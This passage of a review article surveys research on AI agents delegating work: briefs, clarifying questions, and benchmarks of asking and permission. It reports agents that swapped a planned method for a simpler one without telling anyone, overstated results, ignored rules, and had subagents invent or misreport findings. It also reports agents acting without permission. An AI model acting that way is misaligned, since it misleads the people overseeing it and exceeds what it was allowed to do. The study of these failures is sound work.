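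The study's comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly makes it more useful. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, so someone who read only the failures would have blamed it for about a third of them. Sticking to a wrong view of the question after a correction was much more common in failures (60%) than in successes (8%). Cemri and colleagues' percentages have no such comparison, so a type of failure that is frequent in their records may be nearly harmless.

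The comparison is slightly uneven because the model that labeled the failed debates was told that they had failed, while the one that labeled the successful debates wasn't told the outcome. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large differences between the two groups.

They also compared setups that differed in one respect on the same questions, which logs alone don't allow. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. Missing information evidently caused many of the failures, but that information was evidence rather than instructions. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't change the failure rate significantly, and giving them explicit roles such as "Skeptic" or "Verifier" had no detectable effect. The result for roles fits the earlier point that an executor learns very little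 from a role name. However, the agents were open models, some with as few as 3 billion parameters, and stronger models might make better use of a role.

### Four attempts at a research paper

Case reports cover far fewer runs but describe each in more detail. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the ideas and wrote the hypotheses and plans, and Claude Code carried out the plans. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research, which took 48 of 254 submissions.

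Because one model wrote the plan and another executed it, the case notes show both the brief and what the executor did with it.

| Project | Faults in the plan or instructions | Faults in carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi (failed) | All the code had to fit in one file; the idea misread an earlier paper | Kept returning to an outdated library; wrote a simplified prototype |
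| Planning ahead in a simulated world with chance events (failed) | Test too easy to separate the methods; one random seed; too much computation for the time limit | Replaced the planning method under study with a simpler one |
| Training a simulated world on how a vision model perceives images (failed) | Fixed data for a method that has to gather its own; a vague request for "modern ML practices" | Fed in zeros instead of rewards; cut off the learning signal |
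| Detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training (accepted) | None described | Ignored a field in the data; overstated the results |

Two of the failed projects would probably have failed even with a perfect executor. In the planning project, the existing method already avoided every catastrophe in the test environment, so no new method could have done better. In the vision project, the plan was to train the agent on a fixed set of images, but the underlying algorithm, Dreamer, learns by acting and observing the results.

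Both plans were clear on the point that made them fail. Two competent implementers working from either plan would have built the same uninformative experiment, so both plans would pass Ma and colleagues' test on that point. The planner made an error of scientific judgment, which a clearer brief would not have corrected.

The request for "modern ML practices" is vague in an ordinary way. The original Dreamer program uses TensorFlow, a software library that has lost ground to its rival PyTorch. The executor responded to the phrase by rewriting the whole program in PyTorch, which introduced mismatched data formats and the zeros in place of rewards. The resulting baseline performed 95% below published levels, making any comparison with it meaningless. Trehan and Chopra attribute the choice to the model's habit of using whatever is common in its training data. The phrase can also be blamed, because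 it left the model free to follow that habit.

The Hanabi project began with another ambiguous sentence, in a published paper. The paper suggested future work on dynamically identifying or designing a "communication mapping", a shared code that links a player's actions to messages. The idea-writing agent took this to include working out the codes of strangers. Trehan and Chopra wrote to the paper's authors, who replied that they had meant a mapping based on public observations or tasks. They still thought the agent's version was worth testing, so the misreading alone didn't make the project fail.

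In other cases the instruction was clear and the executor didn't follow it. For example, it was told to use a maintained version of the Hanabi software, but whenever an unrelated error came up, it attributed the error to the new version and went back to the old one.

The abandoned planning method is harder to classify because the plan, the executor's judgment and its coding skill all contributed to the failure. The plan explicitly named the method, but it also called for more computation than the limit of six hours on one graphics processor allowed. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1% of its training steps, partly because of a bug in how the executor's code fed data to the planner. The executor couldn't both use the method as planned and stay within the limit. It could have stopped and reported the conflict, which would have been better here, but it rewrote the program around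 a simpler method and carried on.

Some of the failures were clearly memory problems. The coding agent made up its own settings even though the right ones were in the planning files. When writing the paper, it relied on recent results and lost track of the early files that explained the idea, so the draft read like a list of experiments. A brief that points to a file works only if the executor opens the file and returns to it later in the project.

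Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that they didn't test their changes to the system one at a time, and that people, not the agents, ended most of the failed experiments. They also picked the fourth project because it looked feasible, since it mostly involved analyzing data and needed no complicated new model. Its success may be due more to that choice than to better plans.

### Two open research questions

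In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data reaching a tabular model no longer resembles the data it started with. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and GPU credit. The graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

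The original authors deliberately wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, so a bad choice of approach can't be blamed on a missing instruction. Both authors noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, which is good evidence that the agents understood the task. Lack of skill wasn't the main obstacle either. The agents debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistical problems, a deadline extension and a request for a more readable draft.

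The table sets some of the instructions beside what happened. The last column is an interpretation of the published account.

| Instruction | What happened | Likely source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judges the exploration sufficient | The agent on personas settled on a method after 5 hours | Judgment, helped by the exception |
| Keep to the page limit | Both papers ran over | Memory |
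| Use the one paid review | Only one of the two agents did | Memory |
| Use the remaining budget | Both left more than half of the model budget unspent | Judgment |
| Produce a paper | The agent on tables failed to build a detector and argued that none was possible | Partly the brief, which had no option to report failure |

The last row is the clearest example of a failure that the brief may have caused. Kirgis and colleagues concede that requiring a paper, with no option to abstain, may have led the agent to report a negative result that its evidence didn't support. They add that a human researcher would probably have changed course much earlier, while there was still time and money to try another approach.

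The case of the exploration rule is less clear. Kirgis and colleagues write that the agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time and then ignored them. But the rule had an exception that let a subagent end the exploration early, so stopping after five hours may have been allowed. If so, the agent followed the rule, but the rule was not worded to require what its writers wanted.

More detail about what makes a good paper would probably not have helped. The agents already had a conference review form and a subagent that used it to review each draft. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the human graders' objections, such as the use of hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't fix the underlying problems.

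The researchers reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether the harness was at fault. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. A stated limit evidently isn't enough for an agent to pace itself. Most of the other failures recurred, so they don't seem specific to one model or harness.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the forgotten rules to the harness shortening long conversations to make room for more. A software bug made this worse by resetting the agents' sessions, 14 times in the run on tables and five times in the run on personas. Despite that difference, the two runs failed in much the same ways, which suggests the resets weren't the main cause.

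Delegation went better than in *Lost in Delegation*. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the orchestrator caught every one. The researchers had specifically told it to double-check its subagents' work.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in this kind of work.

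### Blaming the brief or its reader

Cemri and colleagues describe a small failure that could be blamed on either of two agents. A supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app and gave an email address as the username. The second agent read in the app's documentation that the username was the account's phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported that the details were wrong and asked for the correct ones, without mentioning the phone number. More failed attempts followed.

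The researchers classify this failure as withholding information, which blames the executor. The blame could also go to the brief, which contained a wrong detail, or to the supervisor, which didn't ask what was wrong with the username. All three descriptions are true, and fixing any one of these problems would probably have saved the task. The log of what each agent wrote isn't enough to determine which agent should have acted differently.

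Experts who study the same logs also disagree. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't agree on whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgment or got stuck on their first interpretation. Before the runs, they had surveyed 12 collaborators. Two-thirds thought the harness might explain a failure, and nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get caught in errors they couldn't fix, but that didn't happen. People with such expectations could easily find support for them in several days of logs.

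A more explicit brief didn't fix the failure in one task that Cemri and colleagues reran. In the first run, a user asked ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a daily five-letter word. The brief didn't say where the words should come from, and ChatDev built a game with a small fixed list. From the first log alone, the brief looks responsible. For the rerun, the researchers explicitly asked for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank, but ChatDev still used a fixed list and made new errors as well.

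That is only one game. When the researchers instead improved the agents' role descriptions and left the user's prompts and the model unchanged, ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. The system's internal instructions therefore caused some of its failures, though the original logs could not have shown which ones.

For long research projects, this kind of check is expensive. Comparing two versions of a brief on one of Kirgis and colleagues' questions, with five runs each at the full budget, would cost up to

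2 × 5 × $3,000 = $30,000

in model use alone, and the paper's original authors would have ten manuscripts to grade.

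## Trials in which agents can ask for missing information

An agent that notices a gap in its brief can often fix it by asking, which takes less work than rewriting the brief and rerunning a long project. In most of the experiments above, nobody answered such questions. Most of the trials below give the agent someone to ask, usually a language model that plays the user and has the complete task.

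*LHAW* lists three costs of asking: a question interrupts the user, the work stops until the answer arrives, and too many questions wear down the user's trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent guesses a missing detail correctly 80% of the time and that a wrong guess wastes a two-hour run. Guessing then wastes

0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes

on average. A question is worth asking if the user replies within five minutes, but not if the user is in a meeting for an hour. This assumes that somebody would notice the wrong guess. If nobody would, the price is a wrong result, and waiting an hour may be a bargain.

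### How much the answers restored

*LHAW* contains 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using many kinds of tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software). A language model picked out details in each task, such as the exact shade of blue for a header row, and deleted one or two of them. The researchers then ran agents on each version several times and classified it by the outcomes. The last column below shows the average for five models on MCP-Atlas, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

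| Class | What the runs did | Versions | Solved without asking → with asking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All failed | 121 | 10 → 63 |
| Divergent | At least one succeeded, but results differed | 94 | 65 → 73 |
| Benign | All reached the same correct result | 70 | 94 → 94 |

The researchers discarded versions in which the deletion had created a different task rather than an underspecified one. For example, if the original request specified users aged 18 to 34, deleting the age range could leave "Find me all users", which is still a complete request.

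The simulated user answered only questions about the deleted details and otherwise told the agent to use its judgment. Across all classes on MCP-Atlas, the deletions lowered the share of solved tasks from 96% to 44%, and asking raised it to 73%, recovering 56% of the loss. Asking recovered about a third of the loss on SWE-Bench Pro and a fifth on TheAgentCompany, although the comparison is rougher there because several versions share one original task.

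These shares are uncertain because the researchers kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that three of the models had already solved, so those models start from a perfect score that they might not repeat. Some of the apparent loss is then worse luck on a second try, so the answers may have restored more than 56% of the real loss.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the way task versions were selected probably inflates GPT-5.2's gain from asking questions. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical versions and all 69 others, as expected if its own runs were used to classify the versions. With asking, its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, above its 88% with complete tasks. Part of that gain may come from retrying tasks it had failed three times.

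### Too many questions and too few

The next table covers each model's 300 runs on MCP-Atlas in which it could ask a user questions. The totals in the last column are calculated from *LHAW*'s averages.

| Model | Solved without asking (%) | Solved with asking (%) | Runs with a question | Questions in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 78 | 188 | about 210 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 74 | 280 | about 480 |
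| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 72 | 153 | about 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 71 | 167 | about 190 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 65 | 132 | about 140 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked two and a half times as many questions. A language model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any questions, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models. It also criticized the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of those runs. Across models, the judge's most common criticism was that they asked several things at once, though a busy user may prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions.

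The Gemini models tended to ask too little. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%, while GPT-5.2 asked in 87%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two Gemini models asked in 12% and 0% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs there but had the best score without asking, so a low rate can also mean that a model infers missing details from the code well.

*LHAW* also varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user's time. When the user was a supervisor ready to answer, the model asked 266 questions and its partial-progress score rose by 25.6 points. When the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added about 0.06 points each, compared with 0.13 per question with the executive. The model evidently dropped many of its less useful questions when the user seemed busy, but also some useful ones.

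### When the answer arrives

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value during a run. They took 84 of the *LHAW* versions, prevented the agent from asking questions, and gave it the missing detail at a fixed point in the run. The table shows the percentage of cases with at least one success in three runs. "Input" means a data source or file, which counts as context in AM-Bench's scheme.

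| Missing detail | Never given | At 10% of the run | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, and that after the halfway point any answer is worse than none. The MCP-Atlas results partly support this, but those tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the first 10% is just the first action or two. The goal figures also come from only 18 combinations of task and model. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got an answer 90% of the way through the run still did much better than agents that never got one. Earlier answers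 are probably better, but how late an answer can still help depends on the task.

Delayed answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions taken before the answer that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0% to 22% as the answer came later. When agents on that benchmark could choose whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through a run on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in 100 sessions, but it had asked in about a third of its runs in *LHAW*, which used the same benchmark. A model's rate of asking therefore depends heavily on the setup.

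An agent can't ask everything at the start, because some gaps appear only once the work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks with three to five such gaps each. In one, the agent must count "quick pit stops" in a racing database, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could use the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

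With several gaps, an agent that finds most of them can still fail most of the time. If it finds each of four gaps with a 61% chance, independently, it finds all four in

0.61⁴ ≈ 14%

of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 in fact solved 39% of the database tasks within three attempts, compared with 91% when it had all the information. On the coding tasks, no model that had to ask solved more than 9.4%. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solve by guessing, so the drop would be smaller in ordinary work.

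The results also cast doubt on generalizations about model families. GPT-5.2 asked too much in *LHAW*, but GPT-5.4 found only 23% of the gaps in the database tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the family that asked too little, found 59%, and nearly two-thirds of its questions addressed none of the gaps.

### Recognizing a vague task

*Ambig-SWE*, first posted in February 2025, tests separately whether agents notice missing information and whether they use the answers they get. Its models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o shortened 500 software bug reports. Agents had the original report in the Full setting and only the short one in the Hidden setting. In the Interaction setting, they had the short report and a simulated user whom they had to question.

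Interaction helped all six models, by up to 74% over the Hidden setting. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of their success rate in the Full setting, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These percentages differ from the share of the loss recovered. For example, a model that solved 100 problems with full reports, 50 with short ones and 80 with questions would reach 80% of its full score but recover only 60% of its loss. The simulated user could also reveal which files needed changing, information that a bug report may not include.

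In a second test, agents received either a short or a full report and could choose whether to ask questions. Half the reports were short, so an agent that never asked would make the right choice 50% of the time. With a neutral reminder that it could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the short reports and 8% of the full ones. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked on 82% and 3%, for an accuracy of 89%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% accuracy with milder encouragement. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, while Llama, once encouraged, asked on more than 90% of both kinds. The short reports often had code and error messages stripped out, which should have made them easier to spot than real vague reports.

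Good questions were limited to information the agent could not find for itself. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked an average of about four questions, while Qwen asked six and obtained only slightly more information. Qwen also tended to search the code for file locations that the user had just given it.

### Why agents ask about missing goals but not missing limits

Since agents in AM-Bench got no replies, Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have been worth. For every run that asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with the complete brief. Let C be 1 if a run asked and 0 if it didn't, J be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F be that average. Then

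estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

The overall gain is the share of runs that asked, multiplied by the average gain in those runs.

| What the brief lacked | Runs that asked (%) | Gain per run that asked (points) | Overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 75.5 | 24.1 |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 50.3 | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 61.9 | 9.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 56.2 | 6.6 |
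| Constraint missing | 4.9 | 64.8 | 3.2 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8 | 53.6 | 3.1 |

An answer was worth nearly as much when a constraint was missing as when the goal was. The large difference in the overall gain comes mostly from how often agents asked. If they had asked about missing constraints as often as about missing goals, with the same gain each time, the overall gain would have been

0.318 × 64.8 ≈ 21 points

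instead of 3.2. But an agent without a goal has nothing to hand in, so it has a reason to stop. An agent without a constraint has a clear job and working tools, and nothing in front of it suggests that one of the tools is off limits.

Even 3.2 points may be an overestimate, because the figure assumes that asking any question gets the agent everything the brief left out, including a prohibition it didn't ask about. The figure also assumes that the agent asked in time, but an answer can't help if the agent has already opened a protected file.

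Ambiguity has a similar but smaller effect. Agents succeeded less often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but they asked more than twice as often. With answers, their estimated success rate was higher for missing goals (36.6%) than for ambiguous ones (31.6%). Agents can act on a vague phrase, so they have less reason to ask about it.

How often agents ask also depends on the harness, so users cannot rely on the choice of model alone. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete briefs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw, with an estimated gain of 27.2 points, but in 3.0% in OpenClaw, with an estimated gain of 0.4 points.

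### Asking for permission

An agent may have every fact it needs and still lack permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes four responses to a proposed action: take it, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. An agent might ask for a fact with "Which of the two files do you mean?" and for permission with "May I permanently delete this file?" The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, including 48 pairs in which the two scenarios are meant to differ in one respect. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleared out of a folder, and the proposed action is to move a picture to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

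Ten models agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 51% to 73% of scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 55% of the cases where the annotators would have held back, compared with 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A crude rule that looks for risky words agreed with the annotators 69% of the time, more often than eight of the models did. However, the rule's decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. The annotators chose "ask for a fact" in only eight scenarios and "refuse" in one, too few to rank the models on either response.

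All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the task than when they only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but it ended only 4.2% of its runs with tools by asking the user anything. In the runs with tools, the agent had to come up with the action itself, and the prompt didn't mention permission. Pochampally doesn't establish which difference between the tests mattered. A model that says it would check first may still not do so when it carries out the task.

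The same study suggests that giving agents a written rule for when to act and when to ask is an easier safeguard than waiting for them to ask questions. Three models from different companies followed such rules with 97% to 100% accuracy. The test cases were simple and artificial, but the result is consistent with AM-Bench's finding that agents with complete briefs rarely broke a limit.

### Questions nobody can answer

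A sensible question can also end a run without a report if there is no user to answer it. In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 research agents 203 everyday and professional questions and graded their reports. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes replied with a question of their own, and the run could end there because the harness had no user to respond. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but GPT-5.6 Sol still had the highest score of the 12, at 63.4%, so it can't have lowered that model's overall score very much.

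GPT-5.4 showed the same habit in the tests by Wen and colleagues. An executor faces this problem whenever it can message the orchestrator only in its final reply, so its brief should specify whether anyone can answer questions. If nobody can, the executor would usually do better to state its assumption at the top of the report and carry on, at least when the next step is easy to reverse.

### When asking can replace a complete brief

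An agent's questions can replace part of a brief if a missing detail is likely to make the agent stop, someone who has the answer is available, and little work depends on that detail yet. An unclear deliverable often meets these conditions in the first few minutes, so a user who stays that long can reasonably start with a rough request and settle the goal by answering questions. The choice between two data files can often wait until the agent has looked at both.

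Limits on what an agent may do belong in the brief from the start, because agents seldom ask about them and an answer may come too late to undo the damage. A line such as "ask before deleting anything permanently" takes seconds to write. Anything the user knows is unusual also belongs there, such as a private definition of a common term, because the agent will probably assume the ordinary meaning and not realize it needs to ask.

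When an orchestrator wrote the brief, the executor's question goes to the orchestrator, which may have created the gap. If GPT-5's executor had asked whether *The Night We Met* was a book or a song, GPT-5 might well have answered "a song". The question would have helped only if GPT-5 had passed it on to the user.

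## Trials of prompting, examples and training as remedies

Better prompting can mean changing the user's request, the orchestrator's standing instructions (which a developer writes once and the model receives with every job) or the executor's instructions. The standing instructions most directly influence the briefs a model writes, but the largest measured gain comes from adding missing details to the user's request.

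### Completing the user's request

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight projects that engineers had already finished, such as forecasting how many people will occupy a building. Each project has up to three versions of the instructions: the engineer's initial request, a structured request, and the structured request plus the engineer's advice on how to do the work. To produce the structured request, a language model checked the initial one under seven headings: objective, inputs, software environment, reproducibility, deliverables, evaluation and rules for retrying. It then questioned the engineer until every heading was clear.

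None of the eight initial requests was complete, although seven came from people who described themselves as agent builders. Four requests had a clear objective, but everything else was vague or missing in all eight.

The researchers ran six models from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families. In 125 matched pairs of runs, the structured request raised the average score from 27 to 75 out of 100 and the success rate from 5% to 76%. The choice of model mattered much less. With structured requests, success rates ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 88% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

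| Main cause of failure | Initial request | Structured request | Structured request and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear requirements | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty software environment | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Execution mistake | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Weak method | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Unfinished run | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Failed runs | 120 of 126 | 30 of 143 | 45 of 142 |

In many of the 101 failures, the engineering was reasonable but the output was in the wrong form. In one project, all nine Claude runs retrieved the correct weather data but failed because the request hadn't asked for coordinate columns. The table probably overstates how many failures a clearer request would have prevented, because a language model assigned only one main cause to each failure. When the request was unclear, it attributed no failures to execution mistakes, although the models doing the tasks very likely still made some.

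The evaluation heading also covers the scoring rules and passing thresholds, and 30% of the reviewer's 361 questions were about them. Part of the gain therefore comes from telling the agent how the researchers would grade its work. This is somewhat like working for a client, whose conditions for accepting the work are part of the goal.

The engineers took a median of 65 minutes and 16 rounds of questions to write a structured request, while they reported spending 8 to 160 hours on the work itself. But they had already finished the projects, so they knew which outputs and thresholds mattered. Someone starting a new investigation would probably find the evaluation heading much harder to fill in.

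The reviewer's task was easier than IdeaAMBIG's, in which GPT-5.6 Sol rarely found the main gap in a method description. The reviewer had a fixed list of headings and could ask as many questions as it needed. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a reviewer without the headings, so it isn't clear how much the list contributed to the reviewer's success.

### Why listing every requirement can fail

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts for language-model applications. These prompts resemble an orchestrator's standing instructions more than a single brief. Models inferred unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. But when the developer changed the model or the prompt, underspecified prompts were twice as likely to produce worse results, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

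Yang and colleagues found that stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't consistently help. Models can follow only so many instructions, and requirements can conflict. For example, a prompt might demand both a one-page report and an explanation of every assumption. Standard prompt optimizers, which automatically search for better wording, also helped little, but optimizers that took the requirements into account improved performance by 4.8% on average.

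This is consistent with the large gain in Buildrix, where the initial requests left out things an agent could hardly guess, such as which columns a file needed. Stating something the agent would have done anyway helps less, as Lovin and Wallsten found when they told agents which button to click. But a developer may not know which requirements the current model guesses correctly until a new model fails to. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing for unstated requirements and monitoring them over time.

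### Changing what executors do

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two prompt changes to address the delegation failures they had found. The first was an instruction to executors to report the address of any web page they couldn't open. In one earlier run, the orchestrator had sent an executor to the World Bank's website, which blocked access. The executor didn't mention this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

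The researchers tested the change on the 2025 GDP figures.

| Model | Delegation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Optional | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | Forced | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Optional | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Forced | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

GPT-5 regained about a sixth of what it had lost by delegating, while GPT-OSS did worse. Chance could account for much of this, because there were only 30 prompts. Three of the four new scores lie within the 95% intervals for the old ones, and the fourth is just outside. Reporting a blocked page helps only if the orchestrator then suggests another source, which the new instruction didn't ask it to do.

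The second change was a rule against repeating a search in different words. GPT-OSS, for example, had followed "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" with "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". The researchers tested the rule on the book questions with the two models that repeated searches most. Repeats fell from 19.4% to 17.7% of follow-up searches for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. Neither model searched less overall. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the repeats, since an agent's previous search was still in its context.

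Neither change added an instruction for the orchestrator to write more complete briefs. Its standing instructions already included a line about making each subproblem self-contained. Every delegation setup had that line, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

No published trial seems to have changed only the requirements for briefs in an orchestrator's instructions and then measured the executors' results. The closest is Liu's study of handover notes, in which new instructions for the writer made little difference but access to the full record helped a lot. This is consistent with the IdeaAMBIG finding that models rarely notice what is missing from a description.

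### Revising the orchestrator's instructions

Ruan and colleagues improved AOrchestra's orchestrator in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of earlier runs and rewrote part of the orchestrator's instructions. The researchers call this in-context learning, though the term usually means putting worked examples in a prompt. They ran five rounds of six runs each, starting each new round from the version with the best balance of accuracy and cost.

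The second way was to train the small model Qwen3-8B. The table shows both results on the 165 GAIA questions. "Mixed" means the orchestrator could choose among several executor models.

| Orchestrator | Executor | Correct (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mixed | 72.12 | $0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, rewritten instructions | Mixed | 75.15 | $0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.97 | $0.36 |
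| Qwen3-8B, after training | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.48 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.00 | $0.79 |

The rewritten instructions produced five more correct answers, a gain of 3 points (rough 95% interval: −6 to +13). That is about an eighth of the 23-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and untrained Qwen3-8B as orchestrators. The gain could easily be chance, so the lower cost is the more useful result.

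Better briefs probably didn't cause either improvement. The researchers had asked Claude to focus on choosing executor models, deciding when to delegate, and balancing cost against performance. They didn't ask for briefs that give executors more of what they need, so the trial doesn't show how much this kind of rewriting could improve the briefs.

### Training a weak orchestrator

Ruan and colleagues collected about 2,000 records of Gemini 3 Flash orchestrating tasks from another dataset and used them to train Qwen3-8B by supervised fine-tuning. Qwen learned to predict Gemini's action at each point, which was either to delegate with a particular instruction, context and set of tools or to give the final answer.

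Training raised the number of correct answers from 94 to 113, while Gemini 3 Flash got 132 in the same role. It therefore closed half of the gap:

(113 − 94) / (132 − 94) = 19 / 38 = 50%.

The gain of 11.5 points has a rough 95% interval of 1 to 22, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. The trained model also made more attempts per question, so a fairer comparison would have required the untrained model to make as many.

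Training made Qwen a better orchestrator, but at $0.68 per question, the trained model cost nearly as much to run as Gemini 3 Flash and answered 19 fewer questions correctly.

Imitation may also pass on the stronger model's faults. In one GAIA task, the system had to count how many of a museum's twelve zodiac figures have a visible hand. Gemini's first brief included catalogue numbers, apparently recalled from memory, that belonged to unrelated drawings. A weaker model trained to copy such briefs could learn to supply details just as confidently, but from less knowledge.

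### Fixed forms for briefs

The museum task still succeeded on the tenth attempt, partly because each AOrchestra brief has a separate place for findings from earlier attempts. After the executor reported the mistake, Gemini's next brief included a warning against using those catalogue numbers. AOrchestra's template for command-line tasks also has the orchestrator list which earlier steps worked and which failed.

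The prompt template for GAIA executors also includes the user's original question, although Ruan and colleagues describe executors as working only from the instruction and the selected context. Including the question is a simple safeguard against a distorted brief, such as GPT-5's request about the song "The Night We Met". The GAIA results may therefore understate the harm that bad briefs do, because an executor could use the question to partly recover from one. Ruan and colleagues don't report a test without the question.

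*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses stricter forms. Its harness runs engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a loaded plate, with three agents that work in sequence. The first compares the user's request with a checklist and asks about anything missing. When asked to model a cube under compression, a model without the checklist invented the cube's size, material and load and wrote 193 lines of code, while the agent with the checklist replied with questions about seven topics.

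The second agent divides the work into steps and describes each one under three headings: the objective, the approach (including the values needed), and how to verify the result. The third agent builds the simulation from these descriptions alone, without the original specification, so each must be self-contained. Unlike Anthropic's four fields, this format always includes a check that the third agent can carry out.

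The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six standard problems. Eight faults passed the checks on the steps where they occurred, and two of these were in the written plan. In both cases, the executor had followed the plan, but a later step needed a detail that the planner hadn't foreseen. The agents repaired both faults.

A complete form can still contain the wrong instruction. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, acted as the engineer and reviewed the work 134 times. It made 27 corrections, all about what the simulation should represent, such as the direction of a load.

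Lei and colleagues didn't run the system without the forms, so the pass rate doesn't show how much the forms helped. The test problems come from published benchmarks and probably contained less for the checklist to catch than an ordinary client's request would.

### Cite a source or declare a guess

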